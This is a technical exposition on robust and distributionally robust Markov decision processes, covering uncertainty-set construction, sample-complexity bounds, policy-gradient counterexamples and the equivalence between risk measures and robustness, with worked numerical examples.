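Other sets remain tractable because the agent has more information. "Lightning does not strike twice" (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits how many times the transition probabilities can deviate from their nominal values. If the agent can observe each deviation, the designer can add the number of remaining deviations to the state and solve the enlarged problem recursively. In the worked update, an adversary with one deviation left could use it to lower the backup by 0.9, or save it for a state where it would do more harm.

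The same researchers later generalized this idea to k-rectangular sets. The agent learns the true transition probabilities of each state it visits. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, whatever the agent has learned, the possibilities for the remaining states form one of at most k sets. An ordinary state-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. A limit of D deviations gives k = D + 1, one set for each number of deviations left. The designer adds the label of the current set to the state. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, researchers have studied k-rectangular sets only for tasks with a finite number of steps.

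The information requirement is hard to meet. A robot that slips once learns that it can slip, but not whether the probability was 0.1 or 0.2. An agent that sees only its next state can't tell how many deviations remain, so it can't follow a policy that depends on that number.

### Policy gradients and their counterexamples

Gradient methods seem to avoid the need for rectangularity. They start from a policy, find the worst model for it, adjust the action probabilities slightly to improve the return under that model, and repeat. This requires no Bellman equation. If the uncertainty set contains only a few models, finding the worst one is easy, whether or not the set is rectangular.

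Several papers claimed that this procedure always approaches the best worst-case policy if the starting distribution includes every state. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this claim is false, including a version in Kitamura's earlier work. The paper's counterexample has three states, two actions and two deterministic models, with γ = 0.9, and the agent tries to minimize cost. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. However, every small change to the policy that always takes the second action increases its worst-case cost. If the procedure starts from that policy with a small enough step size, no action probability ever moves more than three times the step size from its starting value.

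The policy is a local minimum of the worst-case cost. It has the same cost under both models, and any small change that lowers the cost under one raises it under the other, so only a large change of policy helps.

No other fast method can solve all such problems either, unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard for finite sets of models. At γ = 0.9, with costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted cost is at most 10, and guaranteeing a policy within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard. Earlier proofs covered exact optimization or policy evaluation, so they left open whether good approximations were easy to find.

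Even when the transition probabilities are state-action rectangular, it is NP-hard to determine whether any policy keeps each of several costs below a limit in the worst case, as a task with several safety constraints requires.

Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which is enough for the gradient method to work. The first is that every policy has only one worst transition model. The second is that every policy has a worst model whose action values are at least as bad in every state as those of its other worst models. State-action rectangular sets and factor sets meet the second condition. A designer can enforce the first by penalizing the adversary for moving away from the nominal model, although this changes the objective.

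Convergence may still be slow. The bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error ε multiplies the bound by 16, whereas the bound for ordinary MDPs only doubles. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9, so it proves convergence but doesn't usefully estimate the running time.

State-rectangular sets don't always satisfy either condition. Robust value iteration solves these problems when the set is convex. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that the gradient method also reaches the optimum, but this is an open question.

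## Building the uncertainty set from data

The worked update in the previous section limited the adversary to an L1 distance of 0.2. A designer with records of past transitions can calculate such a radius from the number of observations.

For each state and action, the designer counts how often each next state followed and divides each count by the total, n. These frequencies make up the empirical model, which usually serves as the nominal model. A policy chosen by planning with this model alone is likely to earn less than estimated, because chance errors make some policies look better than they are and a search for the highest estimated return tends to pick one of those. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi point out that it does more harm in sequential problems than in single decisions, because the wrong estimates affect the whole planning period.

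### A radius from counts

Let p be the true distribution over S possible next states and p̂ the observed frequencies in n samples. An inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 limits the chance that the two are far apart in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. We can derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the observed frequency of any given group of next states exceeds the group's true probability by t or more with a chance of at most exp(−2nt²).

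Both distributions add up to 1, so p̂ is too high in some states by the same total amount as it is too low in others. The L1 distance is therefore twice the excess in the group of states where p̂ is too high. If the distance is at least ρ, some group has an excess of at least ρ/2. The empty group and the group of all states never have one, which leaves 2^S − 2 groups. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. Hence

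Pr(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ρ) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nρ²/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ρ gives the radius:

ρ = √(2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / n).

Suppose a problem has 20 state-action pairs with three possible next states each, and the designer wants 95% confidence that all 20 sets contain the true distributions. By the union bound, setting δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each pair is enough. The table shows the worked update with the resulting radii, where the next states are worth 10, 5 and 0 and have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

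| Observations of the pair | Radius | Lowest expected next value | Lowest backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 5.53 | 5.97 |
| 390 | 0.20 | 6.50 | 6.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 6.88 | 7.19 |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 7.01 | 7.31 |

In that example, the first action has a nominal backup of 7.75, while the alternative has a backup of 7.3 with certainty. A robust agent avoids the first action until it has observed it about 1,600 times.

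The radius also grows with the number of next states. At the same δ, 1,000 observations with 100 next states give a radius of 0.39, the same as 100 observations with three next states. Larger problems also have more state-action pairs to observe, so the whole dataset must grow roughly with the square of the number of states, as Petrik and Russell (2019) note in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. They show that much of this growth comes from requiring the bound to hold for every group of next states. If the designer knows in advance how the next states rank by value, the bound only has to hold for about S groups, and the radius for 100 next states falls from 0.39 to 0.15.

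### Choosing a distance

L1 distance is one way to measure how far a model is from the data. The next table applies six kinds of uncertainty set to the same update. The last column adds a ditch with value −20 that no recorded transition has reached.

| Set | Condition on a model p | Lowest expected next value | With the unseen ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Every p(s′) is within 0.1 of p̂(s′) | 6.50 | 4.00 |
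| L1 | Absolute differences add up to at most 0.2 | 6.50 | 4.50 |
| KL, likelihood form | Σ p̂(s′) ln(p̂(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ 0.02 | 6.79 | 6.73 |
| KL, relative-entropy form | Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) ≤ 0.02 | 6.81 | 6.81 |
| Chi-square | Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))²/p̂(s′) ≤ 0.04 | 6.83 | 6.83 |
| Wasserstein | Moving probability from p̂ to p costs at most 0.1 | 7.00 | 5.50 |

At these radii, the KL and chi-square sets lie inside the L1 set, which lies inside the interval set. This nesting explains the order of their results, so the table doesn't show that one distance is less conservative than another at equal confidence.

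**Intervals** limit each probability separately. To find the worst model, an algorithm gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the lowest-valued state. This takes a sort and one pass through the states. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) compares two ways to calculate the bounds and favors the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, because its intervals are typically tighter than Hoeffding's. If a next state occurred in 10 of 100 cases, and all 60 intervals in the example must hold with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 0.30 and Clopper-Pearson's from 0.03 to 0.24. Some published shortcuts lack this guarantee, including a method that updates its intervals linearly as data arrive, according to *What Are the Odds?* (2024).

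Intervals let many probabilities take bad values at once, which is their weakness. In the ditch example, the adversary can add 0.1 to the probability of the ditch and another 0.1 to that of the state worth 0, whereas an L1 set lets it move only 0.1 in total. Each probability in an L1 set can change by at most half the radius, which also gives an interval for each one, but *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) shows that these intervals are never tighter than Hoeffding's.

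**L1** sets can be searched just as quickly, again by sorting. Some papers use total variation instead, which is half the L1 distance. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that robust MDPs with L1 sets have a strongly polynomial algorithm. The bound on its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have.

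**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** depends on the order of the two distributions, and Nilim and El Ghaoui use both orders. The likelihood form keeps the models under which the observed counts are reasonably probable. It can include unseen transitions, but any probability given to the ditch must come from states that the agent did reach, which makes the data less probable. The worst model therefore gives the ditch 0.011, against 0.1 in the L1 set. In the relative-entropy form, giving an unseen state any probability makes the divergence infinite, so the set excludes such models. Its worst model multiplies each observed frequency by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the state's value. Both forms require a bisection search for a single number, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of next states.

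Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest setting the radius of the likelihood form by resampling the data or by a Gaussian approximation. With three next states, the approximation gives a radius of −ln(δ)/n, or 0.06 at n = 100. Every model in that set is within an L1 distance of 0.35 of the frequencies, slightly less than the 0.39 from Weissman's inequality. But the approximation is only reliable for large samples, while Weissman's inequality holds for any n.

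**Chi-square** sets also exclude unseen transitions, because the chi-square distance divides by the observed frequency. The worst model changes each frequency in proportion to the gap between that state's value and the average. This lowers the expected next value by the square root of the product of the radius and the variance of the next value, here √(0.04 × 11.25) = 0.67. This result holds as long as no probability would become negative. Otherwise, the algorithm needs a one-dimensional search.

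**Wasserstein** sets require a distance between states. They measure a change to the model as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the table, the states lie on a line in order of value, one unit apart, with the ditch at the end. The adversary makes the moves that lose the most value per unit of distance, so it shifts probability from the state worth 0 into the ditch. If the ditch were ten units from every other state, the adversary would not move any probability there, and the lowest value would stay at 7.00. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) expresses these sets through linear constraints, so a linear program can find the worst model. The program generally needs a variable for every pair of states, which makes it slower than sorting.

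Designers can also rule out unseen transitions. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines its L1 sets to exclude every transition that is impossible under the nominal model. Suilen and colleagues explain that many algorithms for reaching a goal state assume the same possible transitions in every model. Petrik and Russell treated transitions missing from the data as impossible in their experiments, to make the L1 sets less conservative. The data don't justify this step, because by the Clopper-Pearson method, with the same 60 intervals, a transition that never occurred in 100 tries can still have a probability as high as 0.075.

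### Covering the model or bounding the return

With confidence sets, the designer treats the true model as fixed and the data as random. A Bayesian designer instead starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data. A common prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which acts like imaginary counts. In Petrik and Russell's example, the prior adds one imaginary count for each of three next states to real counts of 3, 2 and 5. The totals are 4, 3 and 6, so the average probabilities are 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46.

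To build a credible set, the designer draws many models from the posterior distribution and measures how far each lies from the average. The set is centered on that average, and its radius is the smallest that leaves out at most a fraction δ of the sampled models. Given the data and the prior, the set then contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, but this probability is wrong if the prior is wrong.

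Petrik and Russell argue that an uncertainty set does not need to contain the true model to guarantee a return. A set that contains the true model gives a valid lower bound for every possible value function at once, but the guarantee only requires a valid bound for the value function of the policy the agent will use.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of the difference. An action leads to one of three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the Dirichlet counts are 10, 10 and 1. Only the probability of the third state affects the expected reward, because the other two pay the same. With 80% confidence this probability is at most 0.077, so the expected reward is at least 0.15. (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17, slightly above the exact value.)

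An 80% credible set around the average has an L1 radius of 0.277. The radius is this large partly because the split of probability between the first two states is uncertain, even though that split doesn't affect the reward. The adversary can use the whole radius to make the third state more likely, which lowers the guaranteed reward to 0.025.

Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), avoids some of this waste. It starts with a guess at the value function and builds the smallest L1 sets that give a valid bound for it. It then solves the robust MDP and rebuilds the sets to be valid for the resulting value function as well as all earlier ones. It repeats these steps until the sets already give a valid bound for the newest value function. This may never happen, so the implementation switches to credible sets after 100 rounds.

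One experiment compared RSVF with confidence sets and credible sets on a single action with five next states worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets of each size and a target of 95% confidence. At that target, a correctly sized set should give a bound above the true return about 5% of the time. RSVF did so in 5% of cases. Confidence sets and credible sets never did, so those sets were larger than necessary. RSVF also gave the tightest bounds of the three.

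In two complete MDPs, a river-swimming task and a model of a growing animal population, none of the three methods ever gave a bound that was too high, so RSVF was still too cautious. The earlier *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) reports bounds for a similar population model that are almost twice as tight as those from credible sets. It attributes the remaining caution to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity.

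RSVF provides only a Bayesian guarantee, which treats the data, and therefore the value function computed from them, as fixed. For a guarantee over repeated datasets, the value function varies with the errors in the data, and the conference version of *Beyond Confidence Regions* states that RSVF does not work in that case.

For each action, Lobo and colleagues' algorithm draws models from the posterior distribution, computes the backup under each, and uses a low percentile of the results, without constructing an explicit uncertainty set. They prove that, in some directions, credible sets can grow with the number of states while the sets implied by this method do not.

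### Errors that the radius leaves out

Weissman's inequality assumes that the observations are independent. Suppose a robot's log has 1,000 steps from 100 trips, and the outcome is the same on all ten steps of a trip because the ground doesn't change. The log then contains only 100 independent observations, so the radius should be 0.39 rather than 0.12.

The calculation also assumes that the state is Markov. Suppose a motor fails on 1% of steps when cool and 20% when hot, but the state doesn't include its temperature. If a slow policy collected the data, the motor was nearly always cool and the observed failure rate is close to 1%. With 1,000 observations, the L1 set allows a rate of up to about 7%. A faster policy that keeps the motor hot will have a failure rate near 20%, which is outside the set, and more data from the slow policy would only shrink the set around 1%. Petrik and Russell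 place no conditions on the policy that collected the data, but this is safe only if the Markov assumption holds.

The environment must also stay the same between data collection and use. Records from a dry summer produce a small set around dry-weather frequencies, which may not include any model of an icy yard. Nilim and El Ghaoui's method of planning against dynamics that change at every step doesn't solve this problem, because the dynamics must still stay inside the set.

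Finally, sampling error must be the main error, and it often isn't when the data come from a simulator. Suppose a simulator of the yard gives the three next states probabilities of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, but the real ones are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, because the simulator models foot slippage poorly. The L1 distance between them is 0.2. If the simulated frequencies match the simulator's own probabilities, 100 simulated steps give a radius of 0.39 and the set contains the real model. With a million steps, the radius is 0.004 and the set excludes the real model, because the extra steps reduce uncertainty about the simulator but provide no information about the yard.

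To cover both errors, the radius must be at least b + ρ, where b is the distance between the simulator and reality and ρ is the sampling radius. More simulation shrinks only ρ. Suilen and colleagues note more generally that more data reduce the uncertainty in a robust MDP only under an additional assumption about the application.

Designers can sometimes calculate b. If they simplified a detailed model by merging similar states, they can work out the range of transition probabilities within each merged group and use it as an interval. In other cases, they can use real trials to bound b in the states they test. If the frequencies of 1,000 real transitions from one state differ from the simulator's probabilities by 0.2, adding the sampling radius of 0.12 gives a bound on b of about 0.32 for that state. Applying that bound to states without real data assumes that the simulator is no less accurate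 there.

Without such data, the choice depends on judgment. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) limits the change in each probability to τ and the total change to τ√S in one experiment, because many separate errors rarely all reach their maximum. With S = 100 next states and τ = 0.01, this lowers the permitted total from 1 to 0.1, but the designer still has to choose τ. Designers can also set the radius by trial and error, as with the ranges in domain randomization. They compute policies for several radii, test them in a second simulator or in short real trials, and keep the policy that performs best. A radius chosen this way has no confidence level, so the robust value is no longer a 95% lower bound on the real return.

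## Distributional robustness and its cost in data

Most papers on learning robust policies from data call their subject "distributionally robust reinforcement learning". The phrase has two meanings, only one of which refers to the uncertainty sets of the previous sections.

### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

In the distributionally robust MDPs that Xu and Mannor studied in 2010, the transition model is random. The designer knows only a set of distributions that contains the true one, and the agent maximizes its expected return under the worst distribution in that set.

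In the earlier example, the first action reaches the good state with probability p. Suppose that p is now either 0 or 1, drawn at random on each visit to the start state, and that the chance of drawing 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8. An agent that always takes the first action then reaches the good state at least 60% of the time, which guarantees a return of 0.6 × 4.74 = 2.84 at γ = 0.9. An ordinary robust MDP in which p can take any value from 0.6 to 0.8 has the same robust value.

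Grand-Clément proves that this reduction holds in general if draws are independent across states and every step uses a new draw. Any sequence of states and actions then has the same probability under the random model as under its average, so only the average affects the return. The set of possible averages is always state-rectangular. If it is also convex and closed, robust value iteration solves the problem, and an adversary that can pick a new distribution at every step does no more harm than one that picks a single distribution at the start.

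The same reduction works for Wasserstein sets of distributions over models. Suppose a designer has estimated transition probabilities from each of N hospitals. A Wasserstein set lets the adversary shift every estimate as long as the average shift is at most α. The uncertainty set of the equivalent robust MDP contains the possible averages of the shifted estimates, and each of these lies within α of the average of the original estimates.

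If a single draw fixes the model for the whole run, the agent can learn from what it observes and the reduction fails. In the example, an agent that tries the first action and then repeats whichever action works is guaranteed a return of 4.38. But finding the best policy in this setting is generally intractable, because the problem includes maximizing the average return over two models as a special case.

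Most current papers use "distributionally robust" in the second sense, for an ordinary robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains every model within some radius of a nominal one. The uncertain distribution is then the distribution over next states. The results below all concern this kind of problem.

### Counting samples

In the previous section, the radius came from the data and shrank as the data grew. Research on sample complexity instead fixes the radius, σ, to represent how much the real system may differ from the nominal one, and uses the data only to estimate the nominal model at the center of the set. The sample complexity is the number of observed transitions an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the robust value.

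Most results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any requested state and action. The algorithm samples N next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. It then runs robust value iteration, using the observed frequencies as the nominal model.

For an ordinary MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples required is of the order of

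SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Like the other rates in this section, this one omits constants and logarithmic factors. It is a minimax rate, so it describes the hardest MDPs, and many others need fewer samples. Halving ε multiplies the rate by 4, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

Until recently, known bounds for robust MDPs were too loose to show whether robustness requires more data than learning in a standard MDP. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this depends on the shape and size of the uncertainty set. They studied state-action rectangular sets based on total variation, which is half the L1 distance, and on the chi-square divergence.

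### Why total variation needs less data

For total variation sets, the rate is

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²),

with matching upper and lower bounds over almost the whole range of σ. If σ is smaller than 1 − γ, this equals the standard rate. If σ is larger, it is lower by a factor of σ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust problem needs about a tenth of the samples.

The saving comes from the limited range of robust values. Let D be the difference between the highest and the lowest robust value of any state. From any state, the adversary can send the agent to the lowest-valued state with probability σ, so an advantage in value survives each step with a probability of at most 1 − σ. One step can add at most 1 to the difference. Hence D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)D, which gives

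D ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)).

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, D, the gap between the highest and lowest state values, is at most 9.2, while in an ordinary MDP it can reach 100. When next states differ less in value, the same number of samples gives a more precise estimate of their expected value. In the proof by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples per state-action pair is proportional to D/((1 − γ)²ε²). This gives the standard rate when D is replaced with 1/(1 − γ) and the lower rate when it is replaced with 1/σ.

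The comparison holds ε fixed, which favors the robust problem. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but 11% of a range of 9.2. If a designer instead wants the error to be a fixed fraction of each problem's largest possible range, the same formulas imply that the robust problem needs about ten times *more* samples than the ordinary one.

### Why chi-square can need more

For chi-square sets, Shi and colleagues prove that

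SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples are enough. When σ is about 1, no algorithm can do better in general, so the robust problem needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the ordinary one, or 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the lower bound grows in proportion to σ for radii above about 100, and it exceeds the standard rate again once σ passes about a million. Except near σ = 1, the upper and lower bounds can differ by powers of 1/(1 − γ).

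The extra cost comes from rare events. As the previous section explained, a chi-square adversary lowers the expected next value by the square root of the radius times the variance. If a bad outcome has a nominal probability p, this adversary can raise it to p + √(σp(1 − p)), whereas a total variation adversary can raise it to p + σ. Compare a nominal probability of 0.0025 with one of 0.01:

| Nominal probability | Worst case, total variation (σ = 0.1) | Worst case, chi-square (σ = 1) |
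|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.1025 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.109 |

The difference of 0.0075 stays the same under total variation but grows to 0.057 under chi-square. Near p = 0.0025, chi-square also magnifies a small error in the estimated probability about 11 times, so estimating the chi-square worst case as accurately as p itself takes about 120 times as many samples.

### Kullback-Leibler sets and the rarest transition

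Rare transitions matter even more for sets based on the relative-entropy form of the KL divergence. These sets exclude any transition that is impossible under the nominal model, so an algorithm that has never observed a transition treats it as impossible. Suppose a fall has a nominal probability of 0.001. A sample of 1,000 transitions will contain no fall 37% of the time, and the estimated worst-case probability of falling is then 0. With a KL radius of 0.5, the true worst-case probability is about 0.13. Under total variation, missing the fall changes the worst-case probability by only 0.001.

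The sample complexity depends on q, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds so far and the first lower bounds that cover every radius. If the radius σ is below both q and (1 − γ)², the rate is the same as for an ordinary MDP. Earlier upper bounds did not fall to this rate as the uncertainty set shrank, even though the robust and ordinary problems are identical at σ = 0.

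At the other extreme, a radius of at least ln(1/q) lets the adversary make any possible transition certain. In the worked update with next values of 10, 5 and 0, the smallest probability is 0.1, so a radius of 2.3 is enough to lower the expected next value from 7.5 to 0. The algorithm then only has to learn which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities, which takes about SA/q samples for any ε.

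The table gives the rates for γ = 0.99 as multiples of the standard rate. A range means the upper and lower bounds don't match.

| Set | Radius | Multiple of the standard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | 0.04 | 4 to 100 |
| Chi-square | 1 | 100 |
| KL, q = 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 to 16 |
| KL, q = 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| KL, q = 0.000001 | 1 | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |

The sets with radii of 0.1, 0.04 and 0.02 come from the worked update in the previous section. The total variation set contains the other two but has the lowest rate, so a more powerful adversary doesn't always make learning harder. The lower rate is no reason to prefer this set, since a larger set also gives a lower guaranteed return, and the omitted constants make small multiples unreliable.

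### Less memory, constraints and long-run averages

Robust value iteration must store S²A estimated transition probabilities, which is a billion numbers for 10,000 states and 10 actions. Q-learning stores only one value for each state-action pair, here 100,000. After every transition, it moves the value of the pair it just used toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This update is difficult for a robust agent to use because the next states it observes follow the nominal model instead of the worst one.

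Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for total variation sets by recording some arrivals at high-valued next states as arrivals at the worst state. Their algorithm uses value estimates from an earlier stage of learning to decide which next states to replace. In the worked update, where the adversary lowers the probability of the best state from 0.6 to 0.5, replacing one in six arrivals at the best state has the same effect.

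Their method needs no generative model and learns from one continuous run under a fixed policy. In the version revised in October 2026, the main term of the bound is

1 / (μ · (1 − γ)³ · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²),

where μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-used state-action pair. A second term covers the time the run takes to become independent of its starting state. If the run uses all pairs equally often, μ is 1/(SA), and the main term is 1/(1 − γ) times the rate for robust value iteration. Ordinary Q-learning has the same unavoidable disadvantage, and Jiao and Li expect that robust Q-learning can't avoid it either.

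Constraints complicate learning further, because an agent that must collect a minimum total safety score, even in the worst case, may need to choose its last actions according to how much it has collected so far. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, therefore add the remaining requirement to the state. With a generative model and episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about SAH⁵/ε² samples to miss the requirement by at most ε and earn within ε of the best policy that meets the requirement on every possible run. This benchmark is modest, because a policy that only has to meet the requirement in expectation may earn more.

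Some tasks, such as running a data network, have no natural end and no reason to discount later rewards, so the usual objective is the long-run average reward per step. The rates above give no useful bound for this objective because they grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and Si (2026) replace 1/(1 − γ) with a span, B, which measures how much the starting state can affect total reward in the long run. Their algorithm needs about SAB²/(qε²) samples to estimate the best worst-case average and SAB²/(q²ε²) to find a policy that nearly achieves it.

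Earlier results of this kind required strong conditions, for example that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. For KL sets, Lu and colleagues need only a limit on the radius and a "weakly communicating" nominal model, in which some policy connects any two states that the agent can keep returning to. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, any nominal model and any positive radius are enough, because the adversary can add the missing transitions. The dependence on q may not be necessary for every set. Lu and colleagues report that another team has a bound for total variation without it, under the stronger condition that every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states.

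### States the nominal system never visits

A physical robot has no generative model, so it can only continue from its current state and may never reach the states that matter most in the worst case.

Suppose the nominal yard has a ditch that the robot never falls into. A total variation set with σ = 0.1 still lets the adversary send it there with probability 0.1. The robot can climb out to the left or to the right. One side leads to a return of 10 and the other to a return of 0, but the robot cannot learn which is which, however often it crosses the nominal yard. If it chooses by flipping a fair coin, its expected return from the ditch is 5 instead of 10, which lowers its guaranteed return per trip by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Always climbing left avoids this loss if left is correct and doubles it otherwise.

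*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this problem the curse of support shift and proves a general version with two robust MDPs. In at least one of them, any algorithm's total shortfall from the robust value over K episodes grows in proportion to σK, so the average shortfall per episode never approaches zero. Jiao and Li's bound is consistent with this result because it assumes the run includes every state-action pair. In the yard, μ is 0, so their bound is infinite.

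The difficulty disappears if no decision in the unseen state matters, for instance because a fall ends the run with no further reward. It also disappears if a simulator can place the robot in the ditch, or if the dataset covers every state and action.

A designer could instead choose a KL or chi-square set, which excludes the ditch. The robot can then learn the robust policy from its own trips, but that policy has no guarantee in a yard where the robot can fall in. If the nominal probability q of falling is small but positive, the set includes the ditch, and the robot needs about 1/q attempts at the risky step to fall in once.

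## Aversion to risk and robustness to a wrong model

A robust agent guards against a wrong model, but it still judges a policy by its expected return, so it ignores the risk of getting a low return by chance when the model is right. Risk-averse methods account for that risk. The two approaches are closely related mathematically and sometimes lead to exactly the same policy.

### Two machines

Suppose there are two slot machines. The coin machine pays 0 or 10 on each play, and the player knows that a fair coin decides which. The fixed machine pays the same amount every time, but the player knows only that this amount is between 0 and 10. The coin machine's payouts are uncertain only because of chance, and no amount of data reduces this aleatoric uncertainty. A single play of the fixed machine removes the player's uncertainty about it, which is epistemic because it comes only from ignorance.

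A robust agent's uncertainty set for the coin machine has one member, so the agent values a play at 5 and prefers it to a sure payment of 4. The worst member of its set for the fixed machine pays 0, so the agent takes the 4 instead. An agent that considers only the worst half of the possible outcomes values a play on the coin machine at 0 and takes the 4 there too. This second agent can't value the fixed machine without probabilities for its payment.

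In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) considers risk neutrality natural when a policy will run many times, because good and bad luck average out. The worst half of the possible totals from 100 plays on the coin machine averages 460, which is more than the 400 from 100 sure payments of 4. A player who has to commit to 100 plays on the fixed machine could still get nothing.

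### Risk measures and their worst-case form

A risk measure assigns a single number to a random return. Higher values are better here, though many papers use costs and reverse the signs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes. At λ = 1 it equals the mean, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches the lowest possible outcome.

In the worked update from the section on rectangularity, the next states have values 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the worst half of the distribution includes all the probability on 0 and 5, plus 0.1 of the 0.6 on 10. Its average is (0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10)/0.5 = 5.

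CVaR is also a worst-case expectation:

CVaR(X) = min over q of Σ q(x) · x, with 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ p(x)/λ and Σ q(x) = 1.

An adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/λ. At λ = 0.5, the limits are 0.2 for the zero, 0.6 for the five and 1.2 for the ten. The adversary therefore raises the zero and the five to their limits, which leaves a probability of 0.2 for the ten. The expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5, as before.

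All coherent risk measures have such a dual representation. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- A return that is at least as high in every outcome never gets a lower value.
- Adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to its value.
- Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies its value by that number.
- A mixture of two returns is worth at least as much as the same mixture of their values, so diversifying never hurts.

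With finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure equals the lowest expected value over some closed convex set of distributions, called its risk envelope. For the entropic value at risk, this envelope contains the distributions whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most −ln λ. The relative-entropy set with radius 0.02 in the earlier comparison of distances is therefore the envelope for λ = 0.98.

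The entropic risk measure is

−(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βX)],

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. It isn't coherent, because it fails the third condition. At β = 0.1, it values the example at 6.88, but if every outcome doubles, the value rises only to 12.32. Its dual representation has a penalty instead of a fixed set. The adversary may choose any distribution q but must add KL(q, p)/β to the expected value it is trying to lower.

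### Risk at every step

An agent can apply a risk measure ρ separately at each step. The Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of ρ(r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)),

where s′ follows the known transition probabilities. If ρ is coherent, replacing it with its dual representation gives the robust Bellman equation for a state-action rectangular set. For CVaR, 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution that gives each next state at most 1/λ times its nominal probability. Grand-Clément concludes that the risk-averse problem and the robust MDP are equivalent, so robust value iteration solves both. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, establish a similar link for infinite state spaces and unbounded costs.

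In the worked update, CVaR with λ = 5/7 and the L1 set with radius 0.2 both give a backup of 6.85. The two uncertainty sets still differ, because CVaR only rescales existing probabilities and so leaves out the unseen ditch.

Under this equivalence, a risk-averse agent and a robust agent can choose the same policy for different reasons. For the coin machine, CVaR at λ = 0.5 lets the adversary raise the probability of a zero from 0.5 to 1. A risk-averse agent that has a correct model of the fair coin therefore acts like a robust agent that has no information about the coin's probabilities.

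### Risk on the total return

A designer may care more about the total return of a run than about each step. Two plays on the coin machine pay a total of 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the CVaR of the total, the average over its worst half, is 5. Applying CVaR at each step gives 0, because the worst half of each play's outcomes pays 0. After 100 plays, the stepwise value is still 0, while the CVaR of the total is about 460.

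The stepwise value also depends on when the agent learns the outcomes. If the machine tossed both coins at once and paid the total in a single step, the stepwise value would rise from 0 to 5, even though the total would have the same distribution. According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions and without discounting, only the entropic risk measure and its two limits, the mean and the lowest possible outcome, avoid this problem. Of these, only the two limits are coherent.

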